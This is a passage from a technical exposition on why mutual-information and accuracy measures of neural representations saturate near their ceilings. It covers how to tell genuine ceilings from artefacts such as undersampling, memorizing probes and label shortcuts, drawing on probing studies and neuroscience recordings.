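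Carrara and Ernst (2017), in *On the Upper Limit of Separability*, used this identity in particle physics, where a classifier separates collisions of interest (the signal) from the background. They estimated the mutual information between the label and the measured variables, which is the most information about the label that any classifier could extract, and compared it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the classifier's outputs for signal and for background. The two numbers agree if the classifier is optimal. An optimal classifier gives the same output only to points where signal and background occur in the same ratio, and this loses no information about the label because the ratio alone determines how uncertain the label is.

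### The Gaussian case in numbers

In the simplest model, a probe's scores are normally distributed within each class, with the same standard deviation for both classes. The separation d′ is the distance between the two means divided by that standard deviation. Four quantities can be calculated from d′, using Φ for the cumulative normal distribution.

- The best threshold lies midway between the means, so the error rate is Φ(−d′/2).
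- If one score is drawn at random from each class, the difference between them has mean d′ and spread √2. The AUROC is therefore Φ(d′/√2).
- The probe's yes-or-no answer has 1 − H₂(error) bits of information about the label, where H₂ is the entropy of a two-way split.
- The full score has more, because it also shows which answers are doubtful. The last column of the table gives this amount, from numerical integration.

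| d′ | Error rate | AUROC | Yes-or-no answer, bits | Full score, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 0.921 | 0.369 | 0.486 |
| 4 | 1 in 44 | 0.998 | 0.843 | 0.913 |
| 6 | 1 in 741 | 0.99999 | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| 8 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 − 8·10⁻⁹ | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 − 8·10⁻¹³ | 0.99999 | 0.999999 |

Each row adds the same amount of separation. Increasing the separation from 2 to 4 adds 0.47 bit to the yes-or-no answer. Increasing it from 8 to 10 adds only 0.0005 bit, even though it cuts the errors by a factor of 110. For a small error rate δ, the gap to 1 bit is about δ·log₂(2.718/δ), which is nearly proportional to δ.

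AUROC flattens even earlier. Between d′ = 4 and d′ = 6, the information in the yes-or-no answer rises by 0.142 bit, but the AUROC rises by only 0.002, and both values round to 1.00 at two decimals. An example is misclassified when it strays more than d′/2 from its class mean toward the other class, but a pair is misranked only when the two examples' deviations toward each other add up to more than d′, which is much rarer. Layers whose AUROC rounds to 1.00 can therefore still differ visibly in bits, at least up to a d′ of about 6.

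Real scores only approximately follow bell curves, and near the ceiling the information depends on the tails. If one label in a thousand is wrong, for example, the error rate can't fall much below 0.001 however far apart the means are, and the information levels off at about 0.989 bit.

### How fast the gap closes

The exponential approach to the ceiling also occurs with distributions other than bell curves. Wu, Issa and colleagues proved a general law for it in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* (2021). They study leaks from computer systems, where an attacker observes the same secret many times, with fresh noise each time. Here the secret is the label Y, and the observations H₁ to Hₙ have the same distribution and are independent once the label is fixed.

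A simple bound is that n observations give at most n times as much information as one. This soon exceeds H(Y) and becomes useless. Wu and colleagues instead describe the gap that remains:

−(1/n) · log₂( H(Y) − I(Y;H₁,…,Hₙ) ) → C as n grows

In other words, the gap shrinks roughly like 2^(−nC). For two labels the rate C is the Chernoff information between their distributions,

C = −log₂( smallest value of Σ p₁(h)^λ · p₀(h)^(1−λ) for λ between 0 and 1 )

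The sum is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they never overlap, so C runs from zero to infinity.

The on-off neuron from the first section is on for 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones. For this neuron, the sum is smallest at λ = ½, where it equals 2·√(0.9·0.1) = 0.6. In the long run, each further independent reading of such a neuron should therefore shrink the gap to about 60% of its previous size.

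| Independent readings | Information, bits | Gap to 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.742 | 0.258 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.0027 |
| 20 | 0.99999 | 0.000012 |

Between 10 and 20 readings, each new reading shrinks the gap to 58% of its previous size on average, already close to the predicted 60%. More than half of the 0.0027 bit that remains after ten readings comes from exact ties, in which the neuron is on five times and off five times. About one in 670 sets of ten readings is a tie. In the general proof, too, the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from samples that fit two labels about equally well, and these become exponentially rare as readings are added.

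With more than two labels, the pair that is hardest to tell apart determines how fast the information approaches its limit as observations are added. If two labels produce identical distributions, no number of observations can separate them, and the information approaches the entropy of the label with those two values merged.

The theorem also covers the Sibson and Arimoto families of measures, which generalize Shannon's mutual information. Their limits differ from H(Y), but Wu and colleagues show that, for orders of at least 1, they all approach their limits at the same rate C, so replacing Shannon's measure with one of them would not delay saturation.

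The result applies to discrete observations and only in the long run. Wu and colleagues report that their upper and lower bounds are often far apart for moderate n. For two bell curves, a direct calculation gives a similar law. At large separations the gap for the full score is close to

(√(2π)/d′) · e^(−d′²/8) nats

which is about 8% too high at d′ = 10. Averaging n independent readings multiplies d′² by n, so the exponent again grows in proportion to the number of readings.

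### Nearly separable classes and disjoint classes

In the Gaussian table, a larger separation always gives a larger value. Bell curves overlap everywhere, however slightly, so the information never quite reaches 1 bit. Someone who knew the exact values could still rank two layers by separation, using differences in the sixth decimal.

When two classes have no activation vectors in common, mutual information can't show how far apart they are. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and a neuron's activity lies between 0 and 1 for false statements and between 2 and 3 for true ones. The mutual information is exactly 1 bit. If the activity for true statements moves to between 100 and 101, it is still 1 bit. More data or more decimal places can't distinguish the two cases, because their mutual information is the same. In Wu and colleagues' terms, C is infinite, and a single observation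 is enough to reach the maximum mutual information.

The classes may well be disjoint at every layer of an ordinary network without noise. They are disjoint if the text determines the label and different texts produce different vectors, as in the earlier argument that every layer has the same mutual information with the label.

The overlap in the Gaussian table describes the probe's score, a single number computed from the vector. Two texts with different labels can receive the same score even though their vectors differ. So an estimate of 0.985 bit may mean that the score has lost 0.015 bit that the vector still contains.

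### What a test set can distinguish

Sampling noise hides the difference between two layers long before that difference becomes negligible. Suppose a probe on one layer has an error rate of 0.001 and a probe on another has 0.0001. With balanced classes and symmetric errors, their yes-or-no answers contain 0.9886 and 0.9985 bits of information about the class, a difference of about 0.01 bit.

On 2,000 test items, the worse probe is expected to make 2 errors and the better one 0.2. The worse probe makes no errors on 14% of such test sets, and the better one makes none on 82%. If the two probes err independently, the worse probe matches or beats the better one about 19% of the time.

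A typical result, two errors against none, is weak evidence that one probe is better than the other. If the probes were equally good, both errors would fall on the same probe half of the time.

A perfect test result also leaves the separation uncertain. A probe that classifies all 2,000 items correctly could have an error rate of up to 0.0015, at 95% confidence. That rate corresponds to 0.984 bit, or to a separation of about 5.9 in the Gaussian case, so the test can't distinguish a separation of 6 from one of 10. A researcher would need about 100,000 test items to expect ten errors from a probe with an error rate of 0.0001.

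Estimators that don't use a probe have the same problem. Carrara and Ernst estimated mutual information with a nearest-neighbour method and reported a variation of 0.4% across ten independent subsamples of simulated Higgs boson data. Near the ceiling, the same variation would be 0.004 bit, about thirty times the 0.00013 bit difference between the full scores in the last two rows of the Gaussian table.

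Log loss depends on a probe's confidence as well as its errors, so it can still distinguish two probes that make no mistakes. But a probe's confidence depends partly on the size of its weights, which training can increase without changing the representation.

### The margin of a linear probe

Choi and colleagues propose the margin between classes as a measure of how good a representation is. Researchers often call the layer with the best probe score "good", or its information "easy to extract", without defining either term. Theorem 1 is meant to supply the definition. It assumes two balanced classes that a flat boundary separates with a margin d, and states that a linear probe exists for which

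|I(Y;H) − estimate| < e^(−d) nats

Since the classes are separable, I(Y;H) is the full 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. A margin of 2 guarantees an estimate within 0.135 nats of that, and a margin of 8 guarantees one within 0.0003.

The proof uses a function w·h + b that is above 0 for every vector in one class and below −d for every vector in the other. The probe's score is w·h + b for the first class and −(w·h + b) − d for the second. For every vector, the right label then scores above 0 and the wrong label scores below −d.

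The printed proof puts these scores into the MINE formula. One step requires the average of e^T over true pairs to be no larger than e raised to the average of T. Jensen's inequality gives the reverse inequality, so if the scores of right answers vary a lot, the MINE value for this probe can fall far below the bound.

The theorem holds for the log loss, which is what most people compute. The right label's score exceeds the wrong label's by more than d, so the loss on every example is below ln(1 + e^(−d)), which is less than e^(−d).

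A larger problem is that d depends on the scale of the probe's weights. The margin d is measured in the probe's output, w·h + b, so multiplying w and b by 10 also multiplies d by 10, without moving the activations or the boundary. If γ is the width of the empty gap between the classes, measured in the direction of w, then d is γ times the length of w.

Suppose the gap is 2 units wide at layer A and 0.5 units wide at layer B. If both probes have weights of length 4, their margins are 8 and 2, and layer A looks better. But a probe on layer B with weights of length 16 also has a margin of 8. With no limit on the weights, the estimate can get arbitrarily close to 1 bit at both layers.

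We can therefore use the theorem to rank representations only if we fix the size of the weights. We must also put the activations on a common scale, because doubling every activation doubles γ.

On separable training data, scaling up the weights always lowers the log loss, so their magnitude depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights. In their speech experiments, Choi and colleagues used early stopping, which halts training according to the estimate on validation data. The probes for two layers could therefore have weights of quite different magnitudes.

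The estimate saturates even with fixed weights because e^(−d) is negligible for any large d. But the margin keeps growing after the number of bits stops changing, so it remains informative.

### Usable information flattens too

Usable information reflects how easily a probe can extract the label. For ordinary probes it never exceeds I(Y;H), so with two balanced classes it also has a ceiling of 1 bit.

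For equal-width bell curves, the best possible probe is linear, so the usable information for linear probes equals the mutual information. It flattens as shown in the last column of the Gaussian table.

When the classes are perfectly linearly separable, a linear probe can bring its loss as close to zero as desired by scaling up its weights, so the usable information is exactly 1 bit however wide the gap between the classes is. Usable information therefore can't distinguish two linearly separable layers from each other. It can still distinguish them from a layer in which only a curved boundary separates the classes, because that layer scores lower.

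A researcher could restrict the family further, to linear probes whose weight vectors have at most a certain length. Wider gaps then give higher values, because longer weights can no longer make up for a narrow gap. The values still can't exceed 1 bit, however, and they approach it exponentially as the gap widens.

### The same ceiling in recordings from the brain

Neuroscientists encountered this ceiling in the 1990s, when they measured how much a group of neurons reveals about what an animal is looking at. In *The representational capacity of the distributed encoding of information*, Rolls, Treves and Tovee recorded 14 neurons in the visual cortex of a macaque while it looked at 20 faces, ten times each. A decoder learned each neuron's typical response to each face from nine of the ten trials, then used the responses on the remaining trial to estimate the probability of each face.

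The information about which face the monkey saw rose from 0.33 bits with one neuron to 2.77 bits with all 14. The share of correct identifications rose from 14% to 67%, compared with 5% for guessing. Both increased almost linearly at first, then more slowly as the number of neurons approached 14.

Rolls and colleagues argue that the bend comes from the ceiling, rather than from later neurons mostly repeating what the earlier ones provided. Twenty equally common faces have an entropy of log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, which is the most that any number of neurons can provide about which face was shown. Fourteen neurons with 0.33 bits each would add up to 4.62 bits, which exceeds that limit.

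They tested this explanation in two ways. First, they repeated the analysis with only nine faces and then four, which lowers the ceiling to 3.17 and 2 bits respectively. The curves bent towards these lower values, although the neurons were the same.

They also kept all 20 faces but counted the neurons' activity over 50 milliseconds instead of 500. Each neuron then provided less information, so the group stayed further from the ceiling and the curve was straighter. The last column of the table shows the information the 14 neurons provided together as a fraction of the sum of what each provided alone.

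| Time window | One neuron, bits | 14 neurons, bits | 14 times one neuron, bits | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 0.33 | 2.77 | 4.62 | 60% |
| 50 milliseconds | 0.13 | 1.49 | 1.82 | 82% |

The neurons would seem much more redundant if judged by the longer window alone. The ceiling also distorts the comparison between the windows. The short window yields 40% of the long window's information for a single neuron but 54% for 14 neurons, because the long window's information has less room to increase. The same ceiling effect can make two layers of a network look similar in bits.

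Rolls and colleagues recorded the neurons one at a time and combined the responses afterwards, so they couldn't observe variation that several neurons share on a single trial. They also had few trials, so the confusion matrix for a single neuron needed a correction of 1.16 bits for sampling error, several times the information that the neuron provided. Their main results use the decoder's probabilities instead, which need a smaller correction.

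A simple formula describes the curve fairly well. If there are p equally common stimuli and one neuron provides a share y of the log₂ p bits available, then N neurons provide

I(N) = log₂ p · [1 − (1 − y)^N]

In the formula, each neuron removes the same share, y, of the remaining uncertainty. With 0.33 bits from one neuron, y is 0.076, and the formula gives 2.90 bits for 14 neurons, slightly above the measured 2.77. Samengo derives the formula in *Independent neurons representing a finite set of stimuli* by assuming that each neuron covers a random part of the available information. The overlap between neurons then increases as neurons are added, simply because less information remains uncovered.

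This gives researchers a baseline for judging redundancy. Samengo discusses earlier recordings by Gawne and Richmond, in which a neuron provided 0.23 bits on average about a set of stimuli with an entropy of 5 bits. Random overlap would make two neurons share about 5% of the information each provides. Pairs of nearby neurons shared 20%, which suggests more redundancy than the ceiling alone would cause.

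Samengo and Treves (2001), in *Representational capacity of a set of independent neurons*, model the responses of the neurons themselves. In one version, every neuron has f possible states and no noise, and each stimulus has its own randomly chosen pattern of states. Information is lost only when two stimuli happen to have the same pattern. With enough neurons, the average information is

I(N) ≈ log₂ p − (p − 1)·f^(−N)

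For p = 20 stimuli and on-off neurons, the information is 0.019 bit below log₂ p with ten neurons, and each additional neuron halves the gap. With noisy neurons, the simulated curves also rose to log₂ p and fitted an exponential approach. The result for noisy neurons is empirical, because the formula Samengo and Treves derived for small noise didn't match the simulations.

In their model, the information can also stop increasing entirely. Suppose each neuron responds to only one stimulus, always and without noise. Nineteen neurons that respond to different stimuli can then identify all 20, because if none of them respond, the stimulus must be the twentieth. The information is then 4.32 bits, and adding more neurons doesn't increase it.

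Samengo and Treves warn against reading the plateau as the limit of what the neurons can represent. When the information reaches log₂ p, the neurons already identify every stimulus in the set, so the set is too small to show what more neurons would contribute. Samengo and Treves regard the early slope of the curve as a better measure of capacity, and Samengo recommends measuring it with a set of stimuli that has a larger entropy.

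How soon a curve flattens depends on how distinct the chosen stimuli are, as well as how many there are. When Rolls and colleagues picked different sets of four faces from the original 20, the average information per neuron ranged from 0.04 to 0.57 bits, although every set had the same ceiling of 2 bits.

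## Telling a real ceiling from a false one

A reading of 0.99 bit out of a possible 1 may mean that a layer separates two classes almost perfectly. A histogram built from too few samples can also give this reading when the layer contains no information about the label, and a sound probe can give it when anyone could guess the label from the wording of the text. A researcher can distinguish these cases by changing one part of the measurement at a time (the labels, the amount of data, the probe's input, or the choice of layer) and checking whether the reading responds as it should.

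### Too few samples for the number of neurons

Undersampling can push an estimate of mutual information to its maximum even when the true value is zero. Suppose an experimenter shows an animal 20 pictures, ten times each, and records many neurons at once. If all 200 responses differ, the histogram has 200 entries with one response in each, and the estimated entropy of the responses is log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. Each picture has ten different responses, so the estimated entropy for a known picture is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The estimated mutual information is the difference, 4.32 bits, which is exactly the entropy of the 20 pictures. The estimate would be the same if the responses were unrelated to the pictures, as long as all 200 differed.

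Mölter and Goodhill (2020), in *Limitations to Estimating Mutual Information in Large Neural Populations*, proved that in a large population all samples almost certainly differ, so the estimate equals the stimulus entropy even if the activity has nothing to do with the stimulus. They assume that for any two stimuli, some neurons respond to neither and fire at random, independently of each other. The number of these neurons only has to grow faster than the logarithm of the population size, which is a weak requirement. The probability that all samples differ then approaches 1 faster than any power of the population size.

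Thirty such neurons are plenty if each fires half the time. They have about a billion joint states, so the chance of any match among the 200 responses is about 1 in 54,000. More data helps only in small populations, because with 100 such neurons an experimenter would need over a quadrillion responses to expect one repeat. Real neurons share some of their noise, so Mölter and Goodhill call their assumption of independence a simplification, but they argue that a little independent noise is enough.

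An ordinary network has no noise, but different inputs normally produce different vectors, so the same arithmetic applies. A histogram estimate of mutual information from 4,096-number vectors would give 1 bit both for a balanced true-or-false label and for labels assigned at random by coin flips.

The plug-in estimate of entropy, which treats observed frequencies as true probabilities, can fail with only a few neurons. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) studied networks whose hidden neurons are either on or off, which keeps a layer's entropy finite. To check the estimator, Nothnagel and Geiger drew 1,000 samples of up to 20 independent on-off variables with a known entropy. The estimate fell below the true entropy starting at about seven or eight variables, then levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, the value it takes when every sample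 is different. Their rule of thumb is that about 800 samples are enough for seven binary neurons and 10,000 for ten.

Undersampling makes the estimated entropy of the representation too low and the estimated information about the label too high. A pattern that occurs only once comes with only one label, so it seems to determine that label. The table gives the expected estimates from 1,000 samples when each neuron is on half of the time and the label is a coin flip, so the true information is zero.

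| On-off neurons | True entropy, bits | Estimated entropy, bits | Estimated information about the coin flip, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.98 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 7 | 6.91 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.16 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 15 | 9.94 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 20 | 9.97 | 1.00 |

The simplest test is to shuffle the labels and repeat the measurement. A sound method then returns about zero, while an undersampled histogram returns nearly the same value as before.

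Varying the sample size also helps, but only in the middle of the table. With ten neurons, increasing the sample to 10,000 lowers the value in the last column from 0.63 to about 0.08 bit. With 20 neurons, the same increase leaves it above 0.99 bit. A reading that stays constant as the sample grows may therefore still be false, so it has to be checked against shuffled labels.

The height of a plateau also helps distinguish a real ceiling from a false one. Nothnagel and Geiger trained one network on handwritten digits, and the entropy of a layer settled slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. With 10,000 test images, the undersampling ceiling would be 13.3 bits. They conclude that the layer's activity had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one per digit, so this plateau reflects the network rather than the sample size.

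The cross-entropy bound avoids the problem because it uses held-out examples. If their labels are shuffled, the probe's expected loss can't be lower than the label entropy, so the expected bound is zero or below.

### A probe that learns the task itself

Shuffling each example's label separately can fail to detect memorization. If the same word occurs in both the training set and the test set, a probe can memorize the word's usual label and score well without using anything else in the activations. Shuffling assigns labels to the word's occurrences independently, so the word no longer has a usual label to memorize, and the test doesn't reveal that the probe relied on one in the original data.

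The control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) keep that link and randomize everything else. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary one random tag out of 45, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and the word kept that tag in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that also occur in training, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

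They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers above its word embeddings.

| Probe | Real tags, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real tags but differ by up to 29 points on the random ones. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten lowered the nonlinear probe's score on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which was the most popular way to constrain probes, switches off random parts of the probe during training. It didn't reliably help.

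Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the word embeddings, and that this may explain the small lead in accuracy.

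Hewitt and Liang asked whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues, who recommend using the most accurate probe available, call this a false dichotomy. They also point out that the control task removes the ambiguity of real language by always giving a word the same tag, whereas in ordinary text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training set and guesses the most common tag for new words.

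An experiment in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) supports part of this criticism. A probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper considers the explanation that the representation itself helps with the control task. Although the tags are random, they depend entirely on the word, which the activations encode.

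The objection holds for I(Y;H), because a probe's expected held-out bound can't exceed the true value however large the probe is, so capacity alone can't create a false ceiling. It doesn't apply to the claim that a layer represents part of speech, because a probe could reach 97% accuracy by identifying the word and looking up its usual tag, which would work equally well on the raw text. Low selectivity indicates that the probe could have done this, but doesn't show that it did.

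A more direct test is to split the data by word, so that no word occurs in both training and test. Memorized tags are then useless, and any drop in the score shows how much they contributed. The split should also separate anything else the probe could memorize, which may be a name, a template or a piece of a word.

Controls can also test for other shortcuts, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using only the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can exploit position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves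 each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat this shuffled control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

### A label that the input gives away

A probe can pass the tests so far and still reveal little about the network, because the label may be easy to predict without the representation. The usual remedy is to subtract the score of a simple baseline, as Pimentel and colleagues did with fastText. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show in *Conditional probing* that this subtraction can hide information that the representation adds to the baseline. Suppose a label has four equally common values, or 2 bits, and the baseline supplies one of the bits while the representation supplies only the other. Each scores 1 bit alone, so the difference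 is zero, even though the representation adds 1 bit.

In conditional probing, one probe receives the baseline vector B together with the representation, and the other receives B with zeros in place of the representation. The difference between their log losses estimates

I_𝒱(H→Y|B) = H_𝒱(Y|B) − H_𝒱(Y|B,H)

which is the usable information that the representation adds to the baseline. In the four-value example it is 1 bit.

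Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to test the earlier explanation for ELMo's two layers. When they subtracted the score of the word embeddings, the first layer had 0.20 bits of extra information about coarse parts of speech and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap. Much of what the second layer seemed to lack was information about the word itself, which the embeddings already supply. In RoBERTa, which has twelve such layers, part-of-speech information appeared to decay in the later layers when they used subtraction. With conditional probing, they found that the part not available from the embeddings lasts much deeper into the network.

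The conditional measure has its own ceiling, H_𝒱(Y|B). If the words alone supply 0.95 bit about a true-or-false label, no layer can add more than 0.05 bit, and a small result doesn't mean that the layer is poor. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore measures both ends of the available range. The floor is the best score from a chosen set of simple inputs, such as short runs of letters and words in a statement. The ceiling is the best score from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalized score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

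U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to several published probes. Othello-GPT is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, and its floor uses who placed each disc but not which discs later changed colour. scGPT is a model of gene activity in single cells, and its scores are R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains. The other scores in the table are accuracies.

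| Target | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello squares as black, white or empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Age, gender, education and status of a chatbot's user | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | Scores lie within the floor's error range |
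| scGPT, 10,000-cell dataset | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| scGPT, 20,000-cell dataset | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The user-attribute probes and the truth probes have similar raw scores, but only the truth probes score far above the floor, which is the score achievable from the text alone. Even for truth, the result depends on the dataset. When Garg trained and tested the floor on "larger than" or "smaller than" statements, it reached 0.97 to 0.99 from the wording alone. Testing on a dataset with different wording removes this shortcut, which is why the floor for the translations is at chance.

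A score at the floor doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. The user's attributes are obvious in the role-played conversations, so those conversations can't show whether the model also infers them when they are less obvious.

A plateau far below the label entropy can be a real ceiling, because the input may not determine the label. Garg trained a small network to combine the results of several studies whose true effects vary by an unknown amount. When he moved it to noisier data, the probe's R² for a quantity that depends on this variation fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling, which he could calculate exactly, fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the drop in R² was not evidence that the representation had deteriorated.

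The normalized score becomes unstable when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. With a floor of 0.97, a ceiling of 1 and a probe accuracy of 0.99, the normalized score is 67%. If the probe's accuracy is 0.98, it falls to 33%, a difference of only five answers on a 500-item test. The normalized score also depends on whether it is calculated from accuracy or from bits. For two balanced classes with symmetric errors, accuracies of 0.97 and 0.99 correspond to 0.806 and 0.919 bits, which changes the 67% to 58%. Garg also sets the ceiling to 1 for the published language-model probes, and a stronger text classifier could raise their floors. Near the maximum, reporting the floor and the probe's raw score with their error ranges is safer than reporting the normalized score alone.

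Building a floor takes some care, because the choice of examples can make the answer easier to predict without the model's activations. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found this in their own data in *Character Information in Language Models*. They probed 16 open-weight language models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter or how many times a given letter occurs in it. They had chosen words so that each count was well represented. A letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so word length alone predicted the count with 44% accuracy, against 31% for always giving the most common answer. Only 2 of the 16 models beat the best predictor given just the word and the queried letter.

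With word lengths balanced, the queried letter and the number of repeated letters still partly predicted the answer. After these clues were also removed, 14 of the 16 models beat the floor, which the clues had raised enough to hide a real signal.

### The best of many layers

When a researcher keeps the layer with the highest score, that score is partly luck, because the maximum of several noisy measurements tends to be above the true value. To correct for this, the researcher can choose the layer on one part of the data and report its score on another.

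Acharya and colleagues measured how much picking the best layer inflates a probe's accuracy. They probed 12 layers of each model with 800 examples per task, divided into three parts. For each part, they chose the layer with the highest accuracy on the other two. Taking the peak accuracy across layers instead gave results 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task. Their method doesn't entirely remove the luck in choosing a layer, because the probes used to choose it had trained partly on the examples later used to test that layer.

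An excess of 0.019 hardly matters when two layers score 0.70 and 0.85, but it matters a great deal near the ceiling. Two probes with error rates of 0.001 and 0.0001 differ in accuracy by only 0.0009, so even the smallest excess in that range would account for the whole difference. The largest is almost as big as the 0.021 gain in accuracy from raising the separation d′ from 4 to 6.

The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because accuracy varies less from sample to sample when errors are rare, but a direct calculation shows that the problem remains. If 12 layers all have a true error rate of 0.001 and the researcher tests each on 800 examples, a single layer makes no errors 45% of the time. If the layers err independently, at least one of them is perfect 99.9% of the time. Picking that layer raises the estimated information in its yes-or-no answers from the true value of 0.989 bit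 to 1 bit, about as much as a tenfold cut in errors would add. Neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but a perfect score at one layer of many is still weak evidence that this layer differs from the others.

The same caution applies to choosing among random seeds, token positions or types of probe. A researcher can make all these choices on a validation set and use the test set only once.

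### When the reading survives

A reading near the label entropy that passes these tests is probably genuine, but a genuine ceiling can still distort comparisons. Acharya and colleagues compared how accurately a probe and the model itself could identify a word's last letter. The gap shrank from 0.424 in the smallest models to 0.013 in the largest, with a correlation of −0.81 between gap and model size. But the probe's accuracy was already 0.99 to 1.00 in the largest models, so it had almost no room to rise and any improvement in the model's answers would narrow the gap. The shrinking gap was therefore weak evidence that larger models make better use of what they encode. On the logit scale, ln(p/(1−p)), which doesn't compress differences near 1, the correlation was −0.31 and no longer statistically significant. This missed the threshold they had set in advance for claiming a trend on that scale,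 so they withdrew the claim.

The table lists the tests, with the estimator ceiling and the label-entropy ceiling included for comparison.

| Symptom | Cause | Test and telltale result |
|---|---|---|
| A histogram estimate equals the label entropy, or an entropy estimate sits at log₂ of the number of samples | Undersampling | Shuffle the labels: the reading stays high. Add samples: it may fall, but in many dimensions it won't |
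| A probe scores almost as well on random labels fixed for each word as on real ones | The probe can memorize items that recur in the test set | Split the data by word or other recurring item: the score drops if the probe relied on memory |
| A classifier that sees only simple features of the text scores nearly as high as the probe | The input gives the label away | Add the representation to that classifier's input: little improves. Test on different wording: the probe loses its advantage or keeps it |
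| One layer reads as perfect and its neighbours slightly lower | Choosing the layer after seeing the test scores | Choose the layer on separate data: the peak shrinks or moves |
| Very different data give the same value, near log₂ of the batch size | Estimator ceiling | Enlarge the batch: the reading rises |
| The reading is near the label entropy and the other tests find nothing wrong | Label-entropy ceiling | Shuffle the labels: the reading falls to about zero. Add samples: it stays where it was |

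## Separating representations that both read near the ceiling

Two layers can both score above 0.99 bit and pass every check for a false ceiling, yet differ greatly in how far apart they keep the two classes. To compare such layers, a researcher can report the same result on a different scale, compute a distance that has no maximum, make the task harder with noise or finer labels, or measure how much data a probe needs to learn the task. These options are listed roughly in order of effort, from no extra work to training about ten probes per layer.

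### The gap on a log scale

The cheapest option is to report the information that is missing:

gap = H(Y) − estimated information

For the cross-entropy bound, the gap is simply the probe's held-out log loss, so it requires no new measurement.

Two probes with error rates of 0.001 and 0.00001 on balanced classes give yes-or-no answers that contain 0.9886 and 0.9998 bits about the label, a difference of about 1%. These values fall short of the 1-bit ceiling by 0.0114 and 0.00018 bits, so the worse probe leaves 63 times as much uncertainty about the label. Plotting the shortfall on a logarithmic axis shows this difference clearly.

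The gap between the estimate and the ceiling contains no more information than the original estimate, but it is easier to interpret. For normal distributions with equal variance, it can also be used to approximate the separation d′. If the gap is in bits, √(8·ln(1/gap)) is within 4% of d′ for any d′ from 4 to 12.

Measuring a small gap takes a large test set. The number of errors varies by roughly its own square root, so an estimate based on ten errors is uncertain by about a third. A researcher needs 10,000 test items to expect ten errors from the worse probe, and a million to expect ten from the better one. Far fewer items are enough to show which probe is better. On 5,000 items, the worse probe should make about five errors and has a 0.7% chance of making none, while the better one will usually make none.

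If a probe makes no errors, the researcher should report an upper limit on the gap, since zero has no logarithm. For example, a probe that makes no errors on 5,000 items has a gap below 0.0073 bit at 95% confidence.

Many published test sets are much too small to separate two representations that both read near the ceiling. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes to tell correct answers from false ones in three language models. On one dataset, the best layer of each model had an AUROC of 0.997 or 0.998. But each test set had only 80 answers, and the probes misclassified two or three of them. Even a perfect score on 80 answers is compatible with a true error rate of 3.7%, which corresponds to 0.77 bit of mutual information.

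Wrong labels also limit this method, because they keep even an accurate probe's measured error rate above zero. Two excellent probes will then have nearly the same gap, and the log scale will mostly reflect the quality of the annotation. Good probes make few errors, so a researcher can check each error by hand.

### Distances with no maximum

Another option is to measure the distance between the classes directly. The table uses the earlier example of a neuron whose activity lies between 0 and 1 for false statements. It compares two cases for true statements and shows what happens to each measure if every activation doubles.

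| Measure | True statements at 2 to 3 | True statements at 100 to 101 | If activations double |
|---|---|---|---|
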